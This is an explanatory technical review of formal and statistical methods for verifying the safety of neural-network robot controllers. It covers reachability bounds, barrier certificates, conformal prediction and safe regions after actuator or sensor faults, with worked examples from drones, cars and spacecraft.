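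| Step | Plain intervals | Tracking the link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.63 to 0.97 | 0.67 to 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.39 to 0.89 | 0.49 to 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.16 to 0.87 | 0.34 to 0.69 |
| 4 | −0.07 to 0.89 | 0.22 to 0.60 |

The controller shrinks the gap between different starting states to 0.8 of its size at each step. Plain intervals lose this effect and instead multiply the width by 1.2, before the disturbance adds 0.1. If the failure set is $x < 0$, plain intervals raise a false alarm at step 4. The tighter method proves safety for six steps, and its alarm at step 7 is real, because a constant disturbance of −0.05 takes $x$ from 0.9 to just below zero by then.

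The same thing happens with realistic robots. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) ran an interval-based tool called immrax on a drone model. In up to 95% of cases, the computed sets grew until the numbers overflowed to infinity, making the sets useless as bounds.

### Bounding a network with straight lines

In the example, ReLU was simple because $x$ stayed positive. A real network has many ReLUs, and the input $z$ to some of them can be either positive or negative. If $z$ lies between $a < 0$ and $b > 0$, the software encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

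$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{b\,(z - a)}{b - a}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

It then works backwards from the network's output, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines. For a lower bound on the output, it uses the lower line where the ReLU's weight is positive and the upper line where the weight is negative. The result is a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the true output. Its minimum over a box of inputs is at a corner, so it takes almost no time to find.

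The lines can still be loose. With $z$ between −1 and 1, the upper line gives 0.5 at $z = 0$, where the true value is zero. Splitting the range at zero removes the error because ReLU is a straight line on each half. Verifiers therefore use branch and bound: when the bounds on a box are inconclusive, they cut it in two and try again on each half.

α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier of this kind, processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics card. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to apply it to robots. The engineer writes the controller, the robot's equations and the safety condition as one calculation, so the bounds keep the links between them. The software first searches for a state that violates the condition, then tries to prove the condition with a single pass of bounds, and finally splits boxes until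 it succeeds, finds a violation or runs out of time. The answer is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and "unknown" is not evidence of danger.

Splitting takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving every input range once gives 4,096 boxes for a drone controller with 12 inputs, but about 35 trillion for a walking policy with 45. α,β-CROWN reduces the work by splitting the input that most affects the bound, but a network that responds strongly to many inputs still needs many splits.

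Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify. The verifier's bounds change smoothly with the network's parameters, so training can tighten them directly. Li and colleagues report that, for a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, verification was five times faster for networks trained this way than for networks trained on counterexamples alone.

### DiffReach: many dimensions for a short time

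α,β-CROWN is a general tool for bounding functions. DiffReach, which Shen and Chou built, specialises in following a moving robot. It describes each set by a centre, linear terms that link the quantities in the state, and a box for whatever the linear terms miss. Some earlier tools turned this description into plain intervals whenever they passed it to the network, which discarded the links. DiffReach keeps them.

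DiffReach took 0.20 seconds to bound two seconds of flight for a model of six drones, coupled as if by springs, with 72 state variables. A single drone with 12 state variables took 0.14 seconds. The computed position ranges for the six drones were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. Simulated runs can miss extreme states, so the computed ranges probably exceed the true ones by less than this.

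A ten-joint arm described by 40 quantities was harder to analyze. After one second of motion, the computed range for its gripper was about 1.8 times as wide as the simulated range in one direction and twice as wide in the other. Splitting the starting box into 512 parts reduced both ratios to about 1.5 and increased the run time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds.

Looseness also limits the time horizon over which DiffReach is useful. For a drone with a neural controller, the median volume of the computed sets was 1.9 times that of the sampled ones over the original horizon, but 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These figures exclude cases with infinite sets, which were 42% of cases before splitting and 24% after.

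The sets also don't cover a full test envelope. Shen and Chou put the uncertainty in the starting state, so a persistent wind would have to be modeled separately. They say contact remains difficult, which matters for walking robots because their feet hit the ground at every step. When engineers use a learned model of the robot, the guarantee applies to that model, not to the robot itself.

### ReachECO: repairing a controller that fails verification

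If verification fails, the controller may be unsafe. Retraining can remove one failure but create another elsewhere, and changing only the last command before a collision may be too late to prevent it. The robot in the previous section, which was 0.6 metres from a wall and moving at 2 m/s, needed a different command earlier.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, software that repairs unsafe controllers. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each, so the network's output can be bounded without approximation. ReachECO follows the reachable sets forward until one cannot continue safely, then looks for a different command in the cells involved. If none works, it steps back in time and tries changing an earlier command. It combines the changes into one consistent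 patch, which leaves all other cells unchanged, and verifies the patched controller.

Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise-control policies that had to avoid hitting a car ahead. The repair took 2 seconds on average when the software was given the states from which a crash was unavoidable, and 19 seconds when it was given only the definition of a crash. The resulting guarantee has no time limit, because once every newly computed set of states lies inside the previous one, further steps cannot add new states. The mean reward on the original task also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861.

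| Tool | System | Quantities in state | Period covered | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffReach | Six coupled drones | 72 | 2 seconds | 0.20 s |
| DiffReach | Ten-joint arm | 40 | 1 second | 0.05–0.39 s |
| ReachECO | Cruise control | 2 | Unlimited | 2–19 s |
| ReachECO | Spacecraft docking | 4 | Until docked | 0.25–1.09 hours |

These run times do not show which tool is faster, because DiffReach started from a small box around one state, while ReachECO covered a large region of starting states and its times include repairs. The docking task needed more than 850 steps, and no entry in a 2025 competition between verification tools had certified the benchmark's full starting region, which is smaller than the one ReachECO used.

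The most instructive case is a simulated car steering around two obstacles. The car had no collisions in 1,000 random runs, but verification found a possible one at the third step. This could be a rare failure that the runs missed or a result of loose bounds, and Kresse and colleagues do not determine which. ReachECO took 42 seconds to change the steering in 39 cells, and the new controller passed verification. The repair is useful in either case because the new controller has a proof of safety.

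That proof covers only the modelled conditions. The cruise-control model assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed, so the proof does not apply if that car brakes.

### Certificates that cover all time

An engineer can avoid following sets through hundreds of steps by finding a function that proves safety one step at a time. A Lyapunov function resembles energy: it falls as the robot moves, which shows that the robot settles. A barrier function $B$ is positive inside a region and zero on its edge. For a robot with $\dot x = f(x, \pi(x))$, it must satisfy

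$$\nabla B(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x)) \;\ge\; -\gamma B(x), \qquad \gamma > 0,$$

throughout the region. $B$ may fall, but only at a rate that shrinks to zero at the edge, so the robot cannot cross it.

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, combine the two ideas for a robot that must reach a goal without entering the failure set. Their function, written $C$ here, has to meet these conditions:

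- $C(x) \le b$ at every starting state.
- $C(x) \ge a$ throughout the failure set, where $a > b$.
- $C(x) - C(f(x, \pi(x))) \ge \varepsilon$ at every state outside the goal where $C(x) \le b$, with $\varepsilon > 0$.
- $C$ never falls below some number $m$.

$C$ starts at $b$ or lower and falls at every step, so it never reaches $a$ and the robot never enters the failure set. $C$ also cannot fall below $m$, so the robot reaches the goal within $(b - m)/\varepsilon$ steps.

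The verifier only has to check single steps, so looseness doesn't build up over time. The hard part is finding $C$. Engineers usually train a second network to represent it, use a verifier to find states that violate the conditions, add those states to the training data and repeat. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours for this process on a docking controller with just two layers of 20 neurons. If the attempt fails, a suitable function may still exist.

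### When the real motion differs from the model

A certificate for ideal dynamics can fail when something disturbs the robot. In the earlier example, the next state without disturbances is $0.8x$. Suppose the robot starts at $x = 1.1$ or below, the failure set is $x \ge 1.2$ and the goal is $x \le 0.1$. The function $C(x) = x$ then meets every condition with $\varepsilon = 0.02$. But a push of $d = 3$ at every step takes $x$ from 1.1 to 1.18 and then to 1.24, which is in the failure set. With a push of 0.5 at every step, the robot stays safe but can't reach the goal because $x$ never gets below 0.25.

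Wang and colleagues strengthen the third condition. $C$ must fall by $\varepsilon$ not only at the predicted next state but at every state within a distance $\delta$ of it. If $C$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a perturbation of size $\delta$ can raise it by at most $L\delta$. The guaranteed fall is then $\varepsilon - L\delta$, which is positive as long as

$$\delta < \frac{\varepsilon}{L}.$$

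In the example $L$ is 1, so the proof tolerates shifts of less than 0.02, which correspond to pushes of less than 0.2.

A smoother certificate therefore tolerates larger perturbations. Wang and colleagues tried limiting $L$ during training, requiring a larger fall in $C$, and training on the worst perturbations an attack could find. The table gives the largest $\delta$ that a verifier could certify and the success rates when an attack chose the perturbation at each step. The attacks were of size 0.01 on the pendulum and 0.03 on the docking spacecraft, both larger than every certified bound.

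| Training method | Pendulum: certified $\delta$ | Pendulum: success | Docking: certified $\delta$ | Docking: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0015 | 39% | 0.0094 | 41% |
| Limit on $L$ | 0.0084 | 70% | 0.0172 | 100% |
| Larger fall in $C$ | 0.0033 | 69% | 0.0156 | 100% |
| Worst-case examples | 0.0078 | 89% | 0.0131 | 51% |

Limiting $L$ gave the best certified bounds, raising them by 460% on the pendulum and 83% on docking. The paper's headline figure of 4.6 times is the pendulum gain, which makes the new bound 5.6 times the old one. Training on worst-case examples did best against the pendulum attack but much worse on docking, where the attack was three times as strong as in training.

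Random perturbations would not have revealed any of this, because even when they were as large as 0.05, every controller, including the standard ones, succeeded in every run of both tasks. The success rates come from only two trained models per method, so small differences between the rates mean little.

A robot that has to keep working has no goal at which the proof can stop. For this case, Li and colleagues give a condition that allows for a disturbance at every step:

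$$C(x_{t+1}) \le (1 - \kappa)\,C(x_t) + v.$$

The controller removes a share $\kappa$ of $C$, and the disturbance adds at most $v$. If $C$ starts at or below a level $\rho$ and $v \le \kappa\rho$, then $C$ never rises above $\rho$. In the example, $C(x) = \max(x, 0)$ works with $\kappa = 0.2$ and $v = 0.05$, so this guarantee holds for any $\rho$ of at least 0.25. A robot that starts at 1.1 or below therefore never goes above 1.1 while the push stays within ±0.5.

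These conditions can cover a small fault as well as a push, if the fault's effect on the next state stays within the bound. The effect of a dead motor will often exceed the bound, and the engineer then needs a new model of the damaged robot and a new proof. False sensor readings also need separate treatment, because they change the network's command.

### The oily wheel

In *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a hardware experiment in which the disturbance exceeded the bound. They verified neural controllers for a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that had to visit two places in order without hitting obstacles. The computed sets stayed clear of the obstacles for all 43 steps. The robot then completed the task from all 11 starting states they tried.

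They then put oil on one wheel and started the robot from a state inside the verified region. The robot left the computed reachable sets and hit an obstacle.

The theorem was still correct, but it no longer applied to this robot because the disturbance exceeded the assumed bound. The calculation allowed each step to differ from the simulator by at most 0.002 in each position coordinate and in heading. At full speed, the simulated robot moves 0.22 per step, so a slip that shortens the movement by 1% exceeds this limit.

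In the runs without oil, some paths had already gone slightly outside the computed sets, which Wang and colleagues attribute to errors in the model and in the robot's estimate of its position. The sets therefore did not contain every possible motion of the real robot, so success in all 11 runs did not validate the proof's assumptions. Comparing the measured paths with the computed sets is a better test, and it can reveal a bad bound before any collision.

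A larger bound might have covered the effect of the oil, but it would also have enlarged the sets, possibly enough to overlap an obstacle. A single run with oil is not enough to determine how large the bound needed to be.

### Statistical guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee but needs no equations for the network or the robot. The tester runs the controller $N$ times under randomly drawn conditions and gives each run a score, such as the furthest that the robot strayed from its planned path. The tester then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes as the threshold $q$ the score in position

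$$k = \lceil (N + 1)(1 - \delta) \rceil,$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. A new run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its score is at most $q$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. With 99 runs and $\delta$ at 5%, $q$ is the 95th score. If every obstacle is further than $q$ from the planned path, the next run avoids them all with probability of at least 95%.

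Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, use conformal prediction to check a controller for a simulated car. They plan a path and compute a chain of sets around it, working backwards from the target. From any state in one set, some permitted command takes the car into the next set under any allowed disturbance. They then train a network to steer towards the centre of the next set. The sets guarantee that a suitable command exists, but training only makes it likely that the network will output one. They therefore use conformal prediction to obtain a statistical guarantee for the network itself.

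The guarantee holds on average over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the $N$ runs that set the threshold, so an unlucky batch of runs can produce a threshold that is too low. The number of runs also limits the probability that can be guaranteed. With 99 runs it cannot exceed 99%, and guaranteeing a one-in-a-million failure rate would take at least 999,999 runs.

A proof covers the worst disturbance in the test envelope, however unlikely, whereas the guarantee from conformal prediction assumes that disturbances occur as often as they did in the tester's runs. But those runs can be done on the real robot, which avoids simulator errors. Neither guarantee would have covered the oily wheel if the oil had appeared after the engineers set the bound or finished their runs.

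### Verification without access to the network

An analyst who cannot inspect a network can still estimate its reachable sets by running it. Wang and colleagues did this for the TurtleBot, although they had trained the controllers themselves. At each step they sampled 600,000 states from the current set, ran the controller and the simulator on each, and computed the smallest convex shape containing the resulting states. They then enlarged this shape by 0.03 in case the samples had missed the extremes. Each enlarged set contains the true one with at least 99.96% probability, which compounds to about 98.3% over 43 steps.

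With fewer samples, the sets must be enlarged more. In a simulated task, reducing the sample to 50,000 cut the run time from 66 to 12 seconds but required enlarging the sets by 0.1, which made them overlap an obstacle that the larger sample had shown to be avoidable. The TurtleBot's state has only three variables, and the number of samples needed for equally dense coverage grows exponentially with the number of variables.

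An analyst can strictly prove that a robot is safe without examining its network if the proof covers every command the motors can carry out. For example, an arm bolted to a bench cannot hit anyone on a walkway beyond its full reach, whatever the network does. Such proofs work where the hardware limits the harm, but a humanoid can fall over within its normal motor limits. To prove that it stays up, an analyst has to bound the network's commands for inputs between the tested ones, and test runs alone cannot provide that bound.

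## Safe regions after an actuator or sensor fault

The safe regions in the previous sections apply only to a robot without faults, so after a fault engineers have to recompute them for the faulty robot. The new region is usually smaller, and a robot that was safe just before the fault may already be outside it.

### Why a fault is more than a larger disturbance

A disturbance changes the robot's motion, but the controller can still give every command and still knows the robot's state. An actuator fault takes some of those commands away. If $\phi$ stands for the fault and $\mathcal{U}_\phi$ for the commands that the damaged motors can still carry out, the value function becomes

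$$V_\phi(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\; \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}_\phi} \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} V_\phi\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

For a locked joint, $f$ changes too.

An engineer could instead keep the healthy model and treat the missing torque as a disturbance. The disturbance bound would then have to be as large as the torque the motor can lose, and the analysis would have to allow a disturbance of that size at any time and in any direction, even when the controller commands no torque. A weak motor can't cause such a disturbance, so the resulting safe region would be too small, and for a serious fault it could be empty.

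A sensor fault prevents the controller from matching its command to the robot's true state, even though the motors and physics are unchanged. For example, a robot 0.5 metres from a wall may have to brake when one 0.8 metres away does not. If a faulty sensor reads 0.8 metres in both cases, a controller that relies on this reading gives both robots the same command.

No controller can guarantee safety from outside the safe region. When a fault strikes, the robot must therefore already be inside the region of the faulty system. It also needs a margin, because the old controller stays in charge until something detects the fault. If detection and switching take a time $T_d$, the requirement at the moment $t$ of the fault is

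$$V_\phi\big(x(t + T_d)\big) \ge 0$$

for every allowed disturbance during the delay, with no entry into the failure set in the meantime. Nobody knows when the fault will come, so the healthy robot has to meet this requirement all the time.

### The braking robot with a fault

The robot from the earlier example drives towards a wall at 2 m/s, brakes at up to 4 m/s² and may be pushed forward at up to 1 m/s². It needs 0.67 metres to stop. If the brakes lose half their force, its worst-case deceleration falls from 3 to 1 m/s², and it needs

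$$\frac{2^2}{2\,(2 - 1)} = 2.0 \text{ metres.}$$

The robot was safe 1 metre from the wall before the fault, but after the fault no controller can guarantee that it will stop in time. Under the full push, it hits the wall at 1.4 m/s. With no push, it would stop just as it reached the wall, so testing the fault without the push could miss the danger.

The table gives the distance reading at which the controller must order full braking at 2 m/s.

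| Condition | Reading (m) |
|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.67 |
| Braking starts 0.1 s late | 0.94 |
| Sensor reads 0.3 m too long | 0.97 |
| Brakes at half strength | 2.00 |
| Brakes at half strength, 0.1 s late | 2.41 |
| All three faults | 2.71 |
| Brakes at a quarter of their strength | No distance is enough |

During a delay of 0.1 seconds, the robot covers 20.5 centimetres and the push raises its speed to 2.1 m/s, which also increases its braking distance. The sensor error doesn't change the distance the robot needs to stop. It can still stop from a true distance of 0.67 metres, but the controller has to account for the fact that the true distance may be 0.67 metres when the sensor reads 0.97.

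These faults interact. The same delay adds 27 centimetres with healthy brakes and 41 centimetres with weak ones, so adding up allowances measured separately for each fault would give too small a margin.

To be prepared for a brake fault, a robot must drive more slowly even while its brakes work. At 1 metre from the wall, a robot with sound brakes could safely approach at 2.4 m/s. If it must also be able to stop after losing half its braking force, its limit is 1.4 m/s.

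A learned controller may need more room than this. The one in the earlier example never commands more than 3 m/s² of braking, so the weakened brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s² and it needs 4 metres to stop. If it has between 2 and 4 metres, it can crash even though a better controller would stop in time.

### Actuators that act on their own

A weakened brake still follows commands, but some faults are worse because the actuator no longer does. In 2021, a software failure fired the thrusters of the Nauka module after it had docked with the International Space Station, and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters counteracted them until Nauka ran out of fuel.

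In *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, Bouvier and Ornik (2022) generalize this accident to faults in which an actuator can produce any output within its full range, regardless of its command. They argue that existing methods handle these faults poorly. Robust control requires the unwanted input to be much smaller than the controls, adaptive control requires it to change slowly enough to estimate, and most work on fault tolerance deals with weak or stuck actuators.

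Their theory covers linear systems, in which the effects of the inputs add up:

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu + Cw.$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the system moves by itself, $u$ contains the commands to the healthy actuators and $w$ the outputs of the rogue ones. The controller can read $w$ in real time because every actuator has a sensor. The healthy actuators must cancel whatever the rogue ones do and still have something left to steer with. The set of what is left is

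$$\mathcal{Z} = \{\, z \in B\,\mathcal{U} : \; z - Cw \in B\,\mathcal{U} \text{ for every possible } w \,\},$$

where $B\,\mathcal{U}$ contains every push that the healthy actuators can produce together. A theorem by the mathematician Otomar Hájek then removes the opponent from the problem. The damaged system can reach its target whatever $w$ does exactly when the simpler system $\dot x = Ax + z$, with $z$ chosen from $\mathcal{Z}$, can reach it.

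Suppose a spacecraft moves along a line and has three equal thrusters, each able to push with up to one unit of force in either direction. If the controller loses control of one thruster, the two working ones can together produce up to two units. Cancelling the faulty thruster takes at most one unit, which leaves at least one for steering. With only two thrusters, the working one can cancel the faulty one but may have no force left for steering, so a craft that was drifting towards a space station when the fault began may keep drifting towards it.

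A dead thruster would be much less serious, because the remaining one could still use its full thrust for steering. This agrees with the results in *SmallSatSim*, where the simulated spacecraft coped with dead thrusters but often failed when one was stuck fully on.

*Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2020) proves that a system with $n$ dimensions needs at least $2n + 1$ actuators to survive the loss of control over any one of them, which means three on a line and seven in three-dimensional space. To survive losing control of two actuators on a line, a system needs five. These counts assume that the system doesn't move by itself and that each set of inputs has a limited total energy. If peak force is limited instead, the minimum can differ. For example, four two-way thrusters spaced 45 degrees apart in a plane can overcome any one of them, although the formula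 gives five.

Even with spare force, a system may not be able to recover from every starting point. Bouvier and Ornik prove that if $\mathcal{Z}$ has room in every direction, the healthy actuators can return the system to its resting state from any starting point exactly when $A$ has no eigenvalue with a positive real part, which means that small deviations don't grow exponentially by themselves. A standing humanoid fails this condition even before a fault, and because its motors are limited, it can't recover from every lean. For such a robot, the useful result is a local region around the upright pose from which it can recover.

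They compute a local region of this kind for ADMIRE, a model of a fighter jet. The healthy actuators can cancel the effect of any single uncontrolled actuator except the two that swivel the engine's thrust, each of which has more effect on its own axis than all the others combined. In one scenario, damage to a control surface on the right wing sets the jet rolling at 0.44 radians per second. After 0.16 seconds, the computed set of states that the jet can certainly reach first appears to include level, steady flight.

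In the same example, the full nine-dimensional calculation does not guarantee that the jet can recover within 0.2 seconds from a roll rate of 0.5 radians per second, because the target is outside the computed set. A plot of roll angle against roll rate misleadingly suggests that it can.

The theory shows whether the damaged system can reach a target, but not whether it can avoid the failure set on the way, which a safety claim requires. Bouvier and Ornik leave that to future work, along with nonlinear systems, which include most robots.

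### What a late reaction costs

Cancelling a rogue actuator also takes time, because sensors and motors respond late. By then the unwanted push has already moved the system. Bouvier, Panag and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed resilient trajectory tracking after partial loss of control authority over actuators*, show that the controller can then guarantee only that the system ends up near its target. The distance is at most

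$$\rho = \frac{c}{\mu}\big(e^{\mu T} - 1\big),$$

where $c$ is the strongest push of the rogue actuator, $T$ is the time before the healthy ones can counteract it, and $\mu$ bounds how fast deviations grow. For a short delay this is about $cT$. If $\mu$ is 3 per second, roughly the rate at which a one-metre pole topples, the bound is $0.12c$ for a delay of 0.1 seconds and $6.4c$ for one second. Ten times the delay gives about 55 times the error.

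In one simulation, a 600 kg satellite circles another at about 80 metres to photograph it and must stay at least 50 metres away. It has five thrusters, each of which pushes in only one direction. If one thruster can no longer be controlled, the satellite can still follow its path only if the faulty thruster is number 4, which two others can jointly overpower. Each of the other four is directly opposed by only one thruster, which has no force to spare after cancelling the faulty one.

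With thruster 4 out of control, a delay of 0.2 seconds led to a position error of at most 1.1 millimetres. With a delay of 8 seconds the error was still only 4.1 millimetres, although the formal guarantee no longer applied. Nothing in the results up to 8 seconds indicated that the error would jump to 3 metres at 10 seconds. At that delay the thrusters ran at their limits, and fuel use rose from 1.4 to 503 kg, most of the satellite's mass.

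Such long delays are tolerable only because the thrusters are weak. Even at full power, the rogue thruster moves the satellite by less than a centimetre in 8 seconds. The simulation also assumed exact knowledge of the satellite's state. In these runs, the rogue thrust changed by at most a tenth of its range per second. When the thrust switched abruptly between off and full power, the largest error at a delay of 8 seconds was 19 millimetres.

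### Sensing errors in the reachability calculation

The usual reachability calculation can't handle a false reading, since it picks the best command for the true state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid the problem by fixing the controller first. Their method, RoVer-CoRe, joins the controller, the sensors and the software that estimates the state into one closed system. The only inputs left are the disturbance and the estimation error $e$, and the opponent chooses both. In the notation used earlier, the value of the controller $\pi$ is

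$$V^{\pi}(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\; \min_{d \in \mathcal{D},\; |e| \le \bar e} V^{\pi}\big(f(x, \pi(x + e), d)\big) \Big\}.$$

The controller responds to $x + e$, while the robot moves from its true state $x$. The opponent can change the error at every moment or keep it fixed, so the result covers both noise and constant bias, as long as the error stays within $\bar e$.

For a simple controller, the software can find the worst error exactly. For a neural network, it uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound all the commands the network could give for estimates near $x$, then lets the opponent choose any command within those bounds. This may make the computed safe region too small but never too large, apart from grid errors.

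The result is this controller's safe region under bad sensing, and it doesn't show whether another controller could do better with the same sensors. Finding that out would require a different kind of game, in which the controller has to act on its sensor readings so far. Lin and colleagues leave this to future work.

#### The taxiing aircraft

Lin and colleagues' first case is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s on a runway that extends 10 metres either side of the centreline. As in the study by Chakraborty and colleagues, the steering rule uses a network's estimates of the aircraft's offset and heading. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and set the error bounds $\bar e$ wide enough to cover a chosen share of them. An aircraft starting on the centreline was certain to stay on the runway for 20 seconds when the bounds covered up to 99.68% of the errors.

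The 99.68% figure is the probability that the error on a single image stays within the bounds, not the probability that a whole run is safe. If the camera takes ten images a second and the errors are independent, a 20-second run has almost an even chance of including at least one error outside the bounds. A single large error will rarely steer the aircraft off the runway, but the proof does not cover a run that contains one.

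At 99.7% coverage, the original steering rule failed the check, while rules with other settings passed. Each calculation took two seconds or less, so the researchers could map which settings were safe. The map also helped explain the failures. A rule that responds strongly to the offset overcorrects when the network misjudges the aircraft's position, and one that responds strongly to the heading can hold a course that looks straight while the aircraft drifts off the runway.

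#### The rover in the dark

The second case resembles the gradual loss of a sensor. A rover drives among obstacles at 1 m/s and tracks its position with a camera. In the dark, the possible error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction and by 0.02 radians per second in heading. Switching on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy.

Lin and colleagues checked a planning controller and a neural network trained to imitate it, over five seconds without lights. The network had the larger unsafe region, partly because it imitates imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its commands are loose. They also tested the planning controller with 10,000 random runs from each grid state. These runs missed many unsafe states, including several for which the reachability calculation produced an actual collision. The random estimates settled within the first thousand runs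 even though they were inaccurate.

The researchers then used the calculation to determine when the lights must come on. The failure set was all states from which the rover would crash even with perfect knowledge of its position. For every other state, they computed how long the rover could drive in the dark before the growing error could bring it into the failure set. Switching on the lights by that deadline keeps the rover safe. The network needs the lights slightly earlier than the planner does.

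The same calculation could set a time limit for a robot that loses its position sensor and has to estimate its movement from its wheels, if someone has measured how fast the error in that estimate grows.

On a simpler rover problem, the established tool NNV 2.0 computed unsafe regions 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's. RoVer-CoRe is tighter because it works on a grid, which limits it to a few dimensions. It also requires a bound on the error, but a camera that freezes on an old image can produce an error of any size if the robot keeps moving.

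### Detecting a rotor failure in time

A drone that loses a rotor has a fraction of a second to change how it flies. The system that Zhou and colleagues used for their forest flight predicts the drone's motion from equations and optimises the rotor commands 200 times a second. It contains no learned controller, so it is a useful baseline for learned policies.

The software has two tests for failures in flight and a third for take-off. The first in-flight test flags a motor as failed if it turns at less than a fifth of its commanded speed. This misses a lost propeller, because the bare motor still turns at the right speed. The second test therefore compares the drone's measured acceleration and rotation with the values expected from the rotor speeds, and flags a failure when the missing thrust exceeds 80% of one rotor's maximum. The controller then sets that rotor's thrust to zero in its model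 and stops controlling the heading.

The researchers compared this detector with an earlier one in simulation, using the same flight controller for both. Each cell in the table gives the detection time and the share of 20 flights that succeeded.

| Failure | New detector | Earlier detector |
|---|---|---|
| Motor stops while hovering | 0.032 s, 100% | 0.207 s, 100% |
| Propeller lost while hovering | 0.105 s, 100% | 0.216 s, 100% |
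| Motor stops in a figure of eight at 2 m/s | 0.028 s, 100% | 0.225 s, 70% |
| Propeller lost in a figure of eight at 2 m/s | 0.184 s, 90% | 0.253 s, 60% |

A detection delay of about 0.2 seconds did no harm to a hovering drone but caused many failures in a moving one. A hovering drone has enough margin inside the post-fault safe region to tolerate the delay, but a turning one may not. The exact percentages are uncertain because each test condition had 20 flights. There is even less time at take-off, so the third test only checks whether the drone's sideways acceleration or angular acceleration passes a set threshold. In the simulated take-offs, it detected the failure within 0.02 seconds, and only the new system avoided a crash.

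In a test on the real drone, someone jammed a propeller with a wooden stick while the drone hovered at 1 metre. The software detected the failure within 27 milliseconds, but the drone still sank to 0.45 metres before it climbed back, spinning almost twice a second. The same fall from half a metre would have ended on the ground. One trial can't establish the safe height, but it shows that the drone needs spare height before a failure, even when detection is very fast.

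The path planner also has to respect the drone's reduced abilities. After a failure, it assumes that the opposite rotor is useless too, since that rotor must run slowly to keep the drone balanced. With $\bar T$ as the maximum thrust of one rotor, the planner limits sideways acceleration to

$$a_{\max} = \gamma\,\frac{\sqrt{(2\bar T)^2 - (mg)^2} - f}{m},$$

where $mg$ is the drone's weight, $f$ the air resistance and $\gamma$ a safety factor of at most one. If four rotors can lift three times the weight, a healthy drone can accelerate sideways at about 2.8 times gravity while holding its height, before drag and the safety factor. With two rotors this falls to 1.1. A path planned for the healthy drone may therefore be impossible to follow after the fault, even if the controller does everything right.

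The learned policy in *MAVEN* relied on motion capture and flew with a rotor that was weakened from the start. Zhou and colleagues handled the complete loss of a rotor in mid-flight using onboard sensors, so neither result covers the other's task. They set their thresholds for near-total failures, and a rotor that has lost half its thrust might not trigger them. They also leave the loss of two rotors and strong wind to future work.

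### Predicting the path of a damaged car

The practical question for a car with a damaged steering motor may be whether it can still change lanes. In *Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle* (2024), Schubert, Loba and colleagues predict how far such a car will stray from its planned path. Their research vehicle can steer, drive and brake each of its four wheels separately, and its model-based controller redistributes the work when one wheel fails.

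One study simulated 20,000 lane changes by combining 50 stretches of road in the German city of Braunschweig, 20 sets of manoeuvre settings and 20 vehicle conditions, one undamaged and 19 damaged. The damage limited the steering angle, steering speed or torque of individual wheels. A neural network then learned to use the road, manoeuvre settings and vehicle condition to predict a range for the largest sideways deviation.

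Conformal prediction corrects that range. It runs 2,000 more cases from the simulations through the network, measures how far the true deviations fall outside the predicted ranges, and widens or narrows all ranges accordingly. The corrected range can be narrow for a healthy car and wide for a badly damaged one, whereas a single threshold would be the same for every run.

In one example, the lane is 2.78 metres wide and the car 1.96, which leaves 0.41 metres on each side. The front right wheel can turn through only 2% of its normal steering range. For a lane change at up to 3 m/s², the manoeuvre looks feasible under the 95% range for the car's deviation, which has an upper limit of 0.24 metres, but not under the 99% range, which has a limit of 0.53 metres. The simulated deviation was 0.19 metres. At 2 m/s² the 99% limit falls to 0.27 metres, so a planner that uses the 99% limit could still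 change lanes at this lower acceleration.

The ranges were about as reliable as intended over the whole test set. Ranges meant to hold in 95% of cases held in 93.7%, and those meant for 99% held in 99.1%. But these averages combine easy and hard cases. In 30 worked examples, the deviation exceeded the upper 95% limit three times, all with severely damaged steering. Thirty examples are few, but an operator should check separately how often the ranges hold for the damage that matters most.

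Schubert and colleagues assume that another system has already identified the fault and measured its severity. Their simulations leave out delays, sensor noise and slippery roads. A car that takes half a second to detect a wheel failure will use the wrong prediction during that time.

### The number of fault combinations

Every fault needs its own safe region, and the number of combinations grows quickly. To check a system with $m$ actuators against the loss of any $p$, Bouvier and Ornik have to test $\binom{m}{p}$ cases. If each actuator can also fail in $s$ different ways, the number becomes

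$$\binom{m}{p}\, s^{\,p}.$$

A walking robot with twelve leg joints and five kinds of fault per joint has 60 possible single faults, 1,650 pairs and 27,500 triples. Borquez and colleagues needed about seven hours to compute one safe region for a quadruped described by only four numbers. At that rate, computing one region for each of the 60 single faults would take two and a half weeks, and computing one for each pair would take about 16 months.

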